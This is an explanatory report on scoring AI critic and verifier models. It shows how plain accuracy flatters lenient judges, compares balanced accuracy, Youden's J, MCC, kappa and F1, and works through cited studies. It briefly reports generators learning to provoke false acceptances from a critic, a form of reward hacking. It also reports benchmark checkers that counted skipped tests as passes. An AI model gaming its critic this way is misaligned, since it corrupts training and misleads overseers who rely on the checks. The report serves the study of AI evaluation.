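# Scoring a critic model's verdicts: class imbalance, confidence and locating the error

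## What does a critic output, and what is it scored against?

A critic model is an AI model, usually a large language model, that judges whether a model's answer to a task is right. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator, and one model can fill both roles. Researchers also call the critic a "judge", a "verifier" or a "validator". Critics are useful because generators produce far more text than people can check, and because most questions people ask a model come without an answer key. But a critic may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and anyone who relies on it needs to know how often it makes each mistake. To score a critic, researchers show it answers that someone has already checked and count how often its judgement matches the check.

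### Verdict, confidence and location

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The generator correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and ends up with cos 28° (the correct answer is n = 152). A critic that reads this solution should return the verdict "wrong". It may also give a confidence, say 90%, and the location of the error, which is step 2 when the steps are numbered from 0.

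The verdict is the critic's decision to accept an answer as correct or flag it as wrong. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had their critics reason in writing and then end with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Other critics give graded scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of mathematical proofs that lists the faults it finds and then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details. To convert these scores into verdicts, an evaluator must decide whether 0.5 counts as accepting the proof or flagging it.

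A critic can state its confidence as a percentage, or confidence can be estimated by repeating the check. Shao and colleagues ran 64 separate checks on a proof and took a pass on all 64 as a sign of high confidence. Whether to trust such figures depends on their calibration, meaning how closely the confidence matches the observed frequency of correct verdicts. The location is the step, passage or action that contains the error. In *PROCESSBENCH* it is the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right.

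Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds of model on this task. A prompted critic is a general language model instructed to go through the solution and return the number of the first wrong step, and it can reason at length before it answers. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution, and users often read the score as the probability that the step is right. Some PRMs label each step correct or incorrect. Others return only a number, so the evaluator has to set a threshold. The first step that scores below it is taken as the location of the error, and a solution with no such step counts as accepted. The choice of threshold affects every later result. Zheng and colleagues picked the value that gave the best score on GSM8K, their easiest subset, which consists of grade-school problems.

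*LaSeR* (2025) sorts critics into reward models that return a number and generative verifiers that write a critique before they judge. These two kinds now overlap. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes process reward models that write "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then give an overall verdict.

### What critics are for

The simplest use of a critic is to select answers. A generator writes several answers to one question and the critic picks the best (best-of-N sampling), or the generator keeps trying until the critic accepts one (rejection sampling). *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the critic can't select a good answer that the generator never wrote. The generator can also read the critic's output and revise its answer. A third use is as a training signal in reinforcement learning, where an answer that the critic accepts earns a reward and training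 makes similar answers more common. One critic can serve several of these purposes. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports results for the same critic in best-of-N sampling and in repeated revision, and Shao and colleagues used theirs for training as well.

A critic's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections should be counted separately, because which matters more depends on how the critic is used. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward signals and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrong acceptances that the generator can learn to provoke may stall training or make it collapse. In scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and people review whatever the critic accepts, avoiding wrong rejections comes first. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore limits the share of valid solutions the critic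 may reject and, within that limit, aims to have it reject as many invalid ones as possible.

### The labelled test set

To call a verdict right or wrong, an evaluator needs a label that records whether the answer is correct. A collection of answers with such labels is a labelled test set, which *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls a "golden set".

Labels are easiest to get where an answer key exists. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about medical images and compared each answer with a reference answer. They then gave the critic the image, the question and the proposed answer in a fresh session, without the reference. A critic that could see the reference would only have to compare two answers, which is much easier than the task it will face in use. For puzzles that can have more than one solution, such as Sudoku,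 Lu and colleagues instead checked the answer against the puzzle's rules.

When there is no answer key, people have to do the labelling. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied the feedback that models write on students' faulty Python programs. They estimated the work of labelling five generators' feedback on 366 programs at about 200 person-hours. Another approach is to introduce errors into good material. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took citations from American court opinions and legal briefs, treated them as valid, and produced wrong ones by swapping the cited case or changing only the page number. Three legal analysts who did not know the intended labels agreed with those labels 88% of the time on the opinions and 84% on the briefs, but they reviewed only 23 citations from each collection.

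These labels contain errors, so a critic's correct verdict can be scored as a mistake, or its mistake scored as correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic answer-checkers had rejected. It found that 38.5% were correct and differed from the key mostly in language, formatting or notation. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that check the work of AI agents on tasks from existing benchmarks. They first audited the checking programs that came with those benchmarks, and had to drop 45 of 267 tasks. In 35 cases the official checker counted skipped tests as passes.

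Scoring a critic also requires deciding whether a "correct" solution needs sound reasoning or only the right final answer. In *PROCESSBENCH*, expert annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a right final answer, but in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. If a critic flags one of these flawed solutions, the verdict counts as wrong when the label records only the final answer and as right when it records the reasoning.

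One label per answer is enough to score both the verdict and the confidence, but scoring the location requires someone to mark the wrong step. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave the same result. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

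With labels in hand, each verdict falls into one of four groups. The critic can accept a correct answer or flag a wrong one, and both are right. It can flag a correct answer, which is a false alarm, or accept a wrong answer, which is a missed error. Four quantities follow from these counts:

- Error share is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers.
- Acceptance recall is the number of correct answers that the critic accepts, divided by the number of all correct answers.
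- Error recall is the number of wrong answers that the critic flags, divided by the number of all wrong answers.
- Flag precision is the number of wrong answers that the critic flags, divided by the number of all answers that it flags.

Error share depends on the generator and the choice of test answers, not on the critic. It varies widely. About 7.5% of the labelled feedback items in the study by Jain and colleagues were invalid, while a good checker should fail 3,427 of the 4,993 test cases (69%) in *VerifierBench*.

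Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong, for an error share of 10%. Three critics judge all of them. The lenient critic seldom objects, the strict critic objects readily, and the third approves every answer without reading it.

| Critic | Correct, accepted | Correct, flagged (false alarms) | Wrong, flagged | Wrong, accepted (missed errors) | Acceptance recall | Error recall |
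|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 882 | 18 | 20 | 80 | 98% | 20% |
| Strict | 765 | 135 | 80 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| Approves everything | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but the lenient critic is realistic. Most of the critics that Jain and colleagues tested accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and flagged less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

### Reading other people's names for these quantities

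Most papers report the same quantities under names from medical testing and statistics: true positive rate (TPR), true negative rate (TNR), false positive rate (FPR), sensitivity and specificity. These depend on which class the author calls "positive", and authors disagree. Lu, Jain, Yin, Jin and their colleagues all treat the correct answer as positive, as does *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Verma and *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) treat the error as positive, because the critic is looking for errors. Collot and colleagues also count a policy violation as positive in their worked example.

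A high FPR can mean that a critic is too lenient or too suspicious, depending on how the paper defines it. Jin and colleagues report an average FPR of 71.0% for critics of medical-image answers, meaning that the critics accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, an error recall of 29%. Verma reports an FPR of 34.9% for GPT-4o on court opinions, meaning that GPT-4o flagged about a third of the valid citations, an acceptance recall of 65.1%.

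| Name in the paper | Meaning if correct answers are "positive" | Meaning if wrong answers are "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, sensitivity, recall | Acceptance recall | Error recall |
| TNR, specificity | Error recall | Acceptance recall |
| FPR | Share of wrong answers accepted (1 − error recall) | Share of correct answers flagged (1 − acceptance recall) |
| FNR (false negative rate) | Share of correct answers flagged (1 − acceptance recall) | Share of wrong answers accepted (1 − error recall) |
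| Precision | Share of accepted answers that are correct | Flag precision |

Precision needs extra care because switching the positive class turns it into a different quantity, as Collot and colleagues note, whereas the two recalls only swap values. Lu and colleagues use precision to mean the share of accepted answers that are correct. Jain and colleagues use it to mean the share of a generator's feedback that is valid, which does not measure the critic at all.

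Some papers also define success more narrowly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) plants faults in answers and counts a true positive only when the critic catches the planted fault for the right reason. Any objection to a correct answer counts as a false positive. High recall is harder to achieve under these rules than under the definition of error recall above, which requires only a flag.

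Error rates are also easy to misread when the denominator isn't given. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a language-model critic that wrongly accepted 168 of 500 answers and wrongly rejected 81, and gives the rates as 33.6% and 16.2%. The paper calls these "marginal" rates because they are shares of all 500 answers. Gupta and Joshi repeat both percentages without the denominator, although they define their own error rates within each class. The two ways of counting can give very different rates. The lenient critic's 80 missed errors are 8% of all 1,000 answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

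Finally, a critic may return no usable verdict. Jain and colleagues could not label about 9.7% of their critics' outputs, because fields were missing or did not match the feedback under review. Yin and colleagues keep crashes, time-outs and malformed outputs in the denominator and give no credit for them, which lowers both recalls. Lu and colleagues discard outputs that lack a final answer in the required format, so their rates cover only readable verdicts. A critic that often fails to answer will look better if its failures are discarded than if they are counted. In the running example, all three critics return a usable verdict on every answer.

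## Why does plain accuracy flatter a critic that approves nearly everything?

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. In the running example, the lenient critic gets 882 + 20 = 902 of its 1,000 verdicts right, an accuracy of 90.2%. The strict critic scores 84.5%, and the critic that approves everything scores 90.0%. The lenient critic scores highest even though it misses 80 of the 100 wrong answers, and it is only 0.2 points ahead of a critic that checks nothing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly points out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a person checking its answers who blindly accepts them all is 90% accurate.

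The reason becomes clear when we write accuracy in terms of the two recalls:

accuracy = (1 − error share) × acceptance recall + error share × error recall

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), which examines critics of AI agents, uses the same formula with the agent's success rate in place of 1 − error share. At an error share of 10%, acceptance recall counts nine times as much as error recall. The strict critic therefore gains 6 points of accuracy from its 60-point lead in error recall but loses 11.7 points from its 13-point deficit in acceptance recall.

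### The break-even error share

The strict critic is more accurate than the lenient one when more than about 18% of answers are wrong. The two have equal accuracy when 13 × (1 − error share) = 60 × error share, which gives an error share of 13/73. The table applies the formula to the same three critics at other error shares, with their recalls held fixed.

| Error share | Lenient | Strict | Approves everything |
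|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 74.6% | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| 18% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| 10% | 90.2% | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 84.8% | 95.0% |

The strict critic's accuracy hardly changes because its two recalls are nearly equal, so their weights in the formula make little difference. The lenient critic's accuracy rises 35 points from the top row to the bottom row, although it judges no better.

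A critic beats blanket approval on accuracy only if it catches more wrong answers than it raises false alarms, because each catch adds a correct verdict and each false alarm removes one. At an error share of 10%, the lenient critic catches 20 errors and raises 18 false alarms, so it gets two more verdicts right than blanket approval would. The strict critic catches 80 errors but raises 135 false alarms, so its accuracy is lower than blanket approval's until the error share reaches about 16%. Even at 10%, though, anyone who wants to find the wrong answers would choose the strict critic, provided they have the capacity to recheck the false alarms.

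### Why the problem grows as generators improve

When a generator makes fewer mistakes, error recall counts for less in the critic's accuracy. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge two generators' solutions to problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Nemotron-1.5B was right in 35.0% of its attempts and Polaris-4B in 75.4%. In one condition, GPT-4o saw the final part of each solution but not the long reasoning before it. Its accuracy was higher on Polaris-4B's solutions than on Nemotron-1.5B's (73.0% against 59.2%), but its error recall was lower (34.4% against 58.3%).

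GPT-4o's acceptance recall rose over the same step, from 60.8% to 85.1%. The average of the two recalls, known as balanced accuracy, stayed just under 60%, so GPT-4o had become more lenient without getting better at telling correct work from incorrect work. If it had kept its Polaris-4B recalls but faced Nemotron-1.5B's share of errors, its accuracy would have been about 52%. Its actual accuracy on Polaris-4B, 73.0%, was lower than the roughly 75% it would have scored by approving everything.

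Error recall does not always fall in this way. On the 2024 examination it rose from 59.7% to 63.1% between the same two generators, while accuracy rose from 58.6% to 80.1%. But a larger experiment suggests that it usually does fall. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and critics on mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. To compare error recall fairly, it used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. On mathematics, the critic Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The trend was similar for nearly all critics and in all three domains, while acceptance recall rose slightly as generators got stronger.

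Zhou and colleagues suggest an explanation based on reading individual examples. Weak generators contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to see, whereas a strong generator tends to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so its solution looks sound. They also had a separate model check many solutions for easily visible errors, and it found fewer as the generators got stronger.

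As generators improve, their mistakes become rarer, so missing them lowers a critic's accuracy less. The mistakes are also often harder to see, so critics miss a larger share of them. A critic can therefore become more accurate from one generation of models to the next while catching a smaller fraction of the errors.

### Agreeableness bias in feedback on student programs

In a 2025 study, Jain and colleagues measured the size of this effect using feedback on 366 faulty student programs from 69 high-school assignments. Each of 14 models received the assignment, the student's code and the test cases, and had to repair the program and write feedback on particular lines. The same models then acted as critics of all 14 sets of feedback. They had to find the student's mistakes, compare the code with the repaired version, and mark each piece of feedback "valid" or "invalid" with a short justification.

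Humans labelled the feedback from six of the generators: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5. They counted harmless explanations and useful suggestions about code quality as valid. Feedback was invalid if it gave incorrect advice or referred to code that the student had not written. Of the 5,973 labelled items, 453 were invalid, which gives the error share of about 7.5%.

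Most critics had an acceptance recall above 96% and an error recall below 25%, a pattern Jain and colleagues call "agreeableness bias". The critics also tended to miss the same errors. More than a quarter of the invalid items were missed by all 14 critics, and only 2% were flagged by all 14. By comparison, all 14 correctly accepted about 58% of the valid items.

If 7.5% of the items contained errors, a critic with an acceptance recall of 96% and an error recall of 25% would have an accuracy of 0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 25% = 90.7%. That is high for a critic that misses three-quarters of the errors, yet approving everything would score 92.5%.

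Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest error recall of the 14 critics, at 53.5%, and the lowest acceptance recall, at 83.8%. At the same error share, its accuracy is 81.5%, nine points below the agreeable critic's, but its balanced accuracy is higher, at about 69% against 60.5%. On 1,000 pieces of feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 40 of the 75 invalid items and raise 150 false alarms, while the agreeable critic would catch 19 and raise 37. Which critic is more useful depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, but accuracy counts both mistakes equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro would not match the agreeable critic's accuracy until 30% of the feedback was invalid.

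### The minority veto

The study was meant to estimate what share of a new generator's feedback is valid without labelling it by hand. The simplest estimate is the share that a critic accepts. For Qwen Coder Plus, this ranged from 75.2% to 97.6% depending on the critic, while humans judged 92.8% of the feedback valid. Most estimates were too high, but the largest error, 17.6 percentage points, came from a critic that flagged too much feedback.

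A majority vote among the 14 critics reduced the largest error across the six labelled generators only to 14.8 points. Much of that error came from unusable verdicts. Jain and colleagues matched misquoted feedback to the original and standardized the labels, which cut the missing verdicts from 9.7% to 3.5% and the majority vote's largest error to 4.8 points. The vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the critics tended to approve it.

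They then tried a minority veto, which flags an item as soon as a set number of critics call it invalid. A threshold of four out of 14 critics worked best, but choosing it required human labels. Acceptance recall was 95.5%, error recall rose to 30.9%, and the largest error in the estimated share fell to 2.8 points on the repaired data. (The paper's appendix gives 4.4 points in a comparison on the unrepaired data.) Missing verdicts do little harm to this rule because it counts only explicit objections.

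With an error recall of 30.9%, the veto still missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were close because, at this error share, the invalid items it accepts nearly cancel out the valid items it rejects. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, the veto would accept about 93.5% of all items, one point above the true 92.5%. If 30% were invalid and the recalls stayed the same, it would accept about 88% when only 70% were valid. The veto improves a summary figure for generators of similar quality, but is much less useful for identifying which pieces of feedback are wrong.

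### The regression correction

The second remedy takes the critics' bias as given and corrects for it. For every pair of generator and critic, Jain and colleagues model the share of feedback accepted as

share accepted = (1 − error share) × acceptance recall + error share × (1 − error recall)

The first term covers valid feedback that the critic accepts, and the second covers invalid feedback that it wrongly accepts. With 14 generators and 14 critics, the regression uses 196 observed acceptance shares to estimate 14 error shares and 28 recalls. These observations alone are not enough because a high acceptance share can come from a good generator or a lenient critic. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. The researchers therefore penalised estimates that departed from the values measured on human-labelled generators, and found that the penalty worked best when error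 recall had by far the heaviest weight.

With labels for a single generator, the regression matched the best voting rule. With labels for five, its estimates for the sixth were off by 1.2 points on average. That is a good result, but the labelled generators were similar, with five of the six producing between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Simply averaging the human figures for the other five would have given an average error of about 2.3 points, calculated from the published label counts, so the regression roughly halves the error. It has not been tested on a generator much better or worse than the ones it was fitted to.

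For one critic whose recalls are already known, the equation can be solved directly:

share of correct answers = (share accepted + error recall − 1) / (acceptance recall + error recall − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The lenient critic accepts 962 of the 1,000 answers, so the formula gives (0.962 + 0.20 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.20 − 1) = 0.162 / 0.18 = 90%, the true figure. The denominator measures how well the critic separates right answers from wrong ones. For the lenient critic it is only 0.18, so an error of one point in the share accepted becomes an error of more than five points in the result. For the critic that approves everything it is zero, and the formula gives no answer. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a similar problem with the automatic quality check for a food-ordering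 agent in commercial use. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover a defect rate from a check that flags nothing.

Both the regression and the direct formula assume that a critic's recalls stay the same from one generator to the next. The error share can change, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the direct formula stays unbiased when it does, unlike several alternatives. Jain and colleagues themselves call fixed recalls a strong assumption and note that error recall might depend on the type of error or on the generator. The drop from 68% to 17% that Zhou and colleagues found is direct evidence against that assumption, at least across generators of very different strength.

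Even a small change in the critic's recall can distort the corrected estimate. Suppose a new generator is right 95% of the time and its subtler errors halve the lenient critic's error recall from 20% to 10%. The critic now accepts 97.6% of the answers. Correcting that figure with the old recall gives 97.8% correct, so the estimated error share is 2.2% when the real one is 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one set of recalls for several models can also bias comparisons between them, severely when the correction's denominator is small. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes applying the correction only where the labelled data cover the system under test, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values.

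### One task, one kind of error

All the figures from Jain and colleagues concern feedback on beginners' Python programs. They expect low error recall in other domains but leave testing this to future work. The ordering agent is only weak evidence for it. Its quality check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch, but Zhang and colleagues traced the failures largely to the software around the critic. In a later set of 220 conversations, the critic noted a suspected bug in 125, but nothing connected those notes to the pass-or-fail decision. Some critics instead reject too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

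## Which score should replace accuracy?

In accuracy, the weights of the two recalls depend on how many of the test answers happen to be wrong. The simplest repair is to give each recall a weight of one half, whatever the error share:

balanced accuracy = (acceptance recall + error recall) / 2

In the running example, the lenient critic has a balanced accuracy of 59% and the strict critic 82.5%. A critic that approves everything scores 50%, as does one that flags everything or tosses a coin. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls this score "macro recall" and interprets it as the accuracy the critic would have if we reweighted the test set so that correct and wrong answers each counted for half.

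Youden's J holds the same information on a different scale:

J = acceptance recall + error recall − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The lenient critic has a J of 0.18, the strict critic 0.65 and blanket approval 0. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) explains J with students who copy some of the right answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. A student who copies 25% of the answers has an expected J of 0.25, regardless of how many right answers are "yes" or how often the student guesses "yes". Similarly, the lenient critic performs as if it had copied the correct labels for 18% of the answers and flagged about 2% of the others at random.

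### F1 and the choice of positive class

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for whichever class the evaluator calls positive. In counts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false alarms + missed errors)

The true positives are either the accepted correct answers or the flagged wrong answers, depending on which class is positive, and this choice can reverse the ranking of critics. With "correct" as positive, the lenient critic (1,764/1,862) and the critic that approves everything (1,800/1,900) both score 94.7%, while the strict critic scores 90.8%. With "wrong" as positive, the strict critic scores 50.8%, the lenient critic 29.0% and the critic that approves everything 0%.

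*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes F1 as especially useful when classes are imbalanced. In the running example, that holds only if wrong answers, the rare class, are treated as the positive class. A paper that reports a critic's F1 therefore needs to name the positive class.

Macro-F1 is the average of the two versions of F1, so it does not depend on the choice between them. It gives the lenient critic 61.9% and the strict critic 70.8%. Some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which would give 64.9% and 74.1%. Opitz cites a proof that the two formulas can differ by up to 50 points. Benchmarks for locating errors add further variants. The F1 in *PROCESSBENCH* combines accuracy on wrong solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and the MR-Score mixes a verdict score with scores for finding the error.

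### Matthews correlation and Cohen's kappa

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between labels and verdicts when both are coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1. It can also be written as J multiplied by a factor that depends on the error share and on the flagged share, meaning the fraction of all answers that the critic flags:

MCC = J × √[error share × (1 − error share) / (flagged share × (1 − flagged share))]

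The lenient critic flags 3.8% of the answers, so its factor is 1.57 and its MCC is 0.28. The strict critic flags 21.5%, which gives a factor of 0.73 and an MCC of 0.47. The formula divides by zero for the critic that approves everything, and evaluators usually set its MCC to 0.

Cohen's kappa starts from accuracy and subtracts the agreement that two independent raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

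The lenient critic accepts 96.2% of the answers, and 90% of the answers are correct. Accepting 96.2% of the answers at random would match the labels 0.962 × 0.9 + 0.038 × 0.1 = 87.0% of the time. The critic's accuracy of 90.2% is only a little better, and its kappa is 0.25.

| Score | Lenient | Strict | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.2% | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| F1, correct answers positive | 94.7% | 90.8% | 94.7% |
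| F1, wrong answers positive | 29.0% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 61.9% | 70.8% | 47.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Youden's J | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0 (by convention) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 |

Every score below the second row ranks the strict critic first and blanket approval last, so any of them would avoid the mistake described in the previous section. They differ in how they change with the share of answers that are wrong. The next table varies only that share and holds the strict critic's recalls at 80% and 85%.

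| Score of the strict critic | 50% wrong | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 82.5% | 70.8% | 50.7% |
| F1, wrong answers positive | 82.1% | 50.8% | 9.6% |
| MCC | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Only balanced accuracy (and with it J) stays the same when the class balance changes. This matters when comparing critics that different papers tested on different answers. Chicco and colleagues prefer MCC overall but recommend J for comparisons across datasets. In their example, one classifier has 70% recall on both classes of a balanced dataset, and another has 80% recall on both classes of a dataset with 5% positives. The second has higher recall on both classes, yet its MCC is 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the first.

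Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as critics in *Reliability without Validity* and recommend a chance-corrected score, such as kappa, as the headline number. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot responses, the critics agreed with human labels 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance correction does not seem to explain the whole gap. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that humans called ties. Also, with the chance level of one third that the paper mentions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, not the reported 0.51. The task also differs from the one considered here, because these critics chose the better of two responses.

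A more basic objection is that kappa was designed for two human annotators, neither of whom is assumed to be correct. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) describes it as a measure of reliability between annotators, not of performance on a task. Collot and colleagues consider kappa's correction for chance irrelevant when the true labels are known.

### The case for balanced accuracy

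Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, want to choose critics for estimating how often each of several generators misbehaves and ranking the generators by that rate. They want a score that does not change with the error share, does not depend on which class is called positive, and covers performance on both classes. Balanced accuracy meets all three requirements, but their main argument is based on how a critic changes the measured difference between two generators.

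The critic flags whatever it does not accept, so the previous section's formula for the share accepted gives

flagged share = error share × error recall + (1 − error share) × (1 − acceptance recall)

Suppose two generators have different error shares and the critic has the same two recalls on both. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant part and leaves

difference in flagged share = (error recall + acceptance recall − 1) × difference in error share

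The factor in brackets is J. If one generator is wrong 10% of the time and another 20%, the lenient critic flags 3.8% and 5.6% of their answers, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 1.8. The strict critic flags 21.5% and 28%, a gap of 6.5 points. J is also the denominator of the correction formula in the previous section.

Their first example compares two critics on 1,000 answers, 8.3% of which contain a policy violation. In this report's terms, a violation is an error.

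| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall | 76% | 57% |
| Acceptance recall | 85% | 92% |
| Missed errors (of 83) | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1, errors positive | 45% | 47% |
| Macro-F1 | 68% | 71% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Critic B scores higher than critic A on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy and J. A's J is 0.61 and B's is 0.49, so A preserves more of any difference between generators. The paper leaves out kappa and MCC, but we can calculate both from its published counts. B has the higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38), and MCC is almost level, at 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B.

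Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario has five generators, with violation rates drawn at random between 1% and 50%, and three critics. Every critic judges 200 answers from each generator, and the best critic is the one that puts the most pairs of generators in the right order. Each critic also judges a separate labelled set of 800 answers, and each score picks a winner from those results. (The paper's appendix gives 2,000 answers in both places for the same results.)

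| Score used to choose | Picked the best critic | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The loss is the share of pairs that the best critic orders correctly minus the share that the chosen critic orders correctly. Making violations rarer in the labelled set more than doubled the loss from using accuracy to choose the critic, but only slightly increased the loss from using balanced accuracy.

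However, the simulated critics are unlike real ones. Their error recall and false-alarm rate are drawn independently from the whole range between 0 and 1, so half of them are worse than a coin toss. Only about 1% would have both an acceptance recall above 96% and an error recall below 25%, the pattern Jain and colleagues found in most of their critics. Because the draws vary so widely, the three critics often have very different values of J. The simulation is therefore more informative about avoiding useless critics than about choosing between two decent ones.

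### When a larger J is not enough

Like the corrections in the previous section, the derivation assumes fixed recalls, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation. Zhou and colleagues found that error recall dropped from 68% for a weak generator to 17% for a strong one. If both generators were wrong 10% of the time, and the critic's acceptance recall were the same for both, the critic would flag 5.1 percentage points more of the weak generator's answers. This would wrongly suggest that the generators differ in accuracy, and the mistake would not be visible in any summary of pooled recalls.

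J also doesn't account for noise in the flagged share. In Collot and colleagues' second example, 20% of 1,000 answers contain a violation. Critic A catches 25% of the violations and accepts 97.5% of the other answers. Critic B catches 20% and raises no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is 61% for A and 60% for B, so they call A the better choice. But if we used these critics to compare two generators with violation rates of 20% and 30%, on 1,000 answers each, the gap in the flagged share would be 2.25 points for A and 2 points for B. B flags fewer answers, so its estimate is less noisy, and its gap is about 2.1 standard errors wide, compared with 1.8 for A. B would therefore be slightly better for comparing generators, the purpose the paper recommends J for.

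MCC ranks B first here, at 0.41 against 0.35. The square root in its formula divides J by the spread of the critic's verdicts, and that spread determines the sampling noise. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, objects to this feature because it gives the higher MCC to whichever of two systems with the same J has more lopsided verdicts, and Ferrer sees no merit in being lopsided. On a balanced test set of 1,000, a system that misses 250 positives and raises no false alarms has an MCC of 0.58, while one that makes 125 mistakes of each kind has 0.50, though both have a J of 0.5. The objection is fair if the verdicts themselves are what matters, but if the aim is to detect a small difference between generators, less noise is an advantage, and MCC measured at a realistic error share is a reasonable choice.

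### The burden of false alarms

Now suppose that people act on individual verdicts, for example by rechecking every flagged answer. They will want to know how many of the flags are right. Flag precision follows from the two recalls and the error share:

flag precision = error share × error recall / [error share × error recall + (1 − error share) × (1 − acceptance recall)]

A critic with 90% recall on both correct and wrong answers has a balanced accuracy of 90%. If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, it catches 45 of the 50 errors and raises 95 false alarms among the 950 correct answers. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are right. The table repeats the calculation for other error shares and for two critics from the running example.

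| Error share | Recalls of 90% and 90% | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 91% |
| 30% | 79% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 50% | 37% | 53% |
| 5% | 32% | 22% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% | 5% | 9% |

The lenient critic has slightly higher flag precision than the 90/90 critic in every row, even though it finds only a fifth of the errors. Like accuracy, flag precision is unsuitable as the only score, because a critic can raise it by flagging only the most obvious mistakes.

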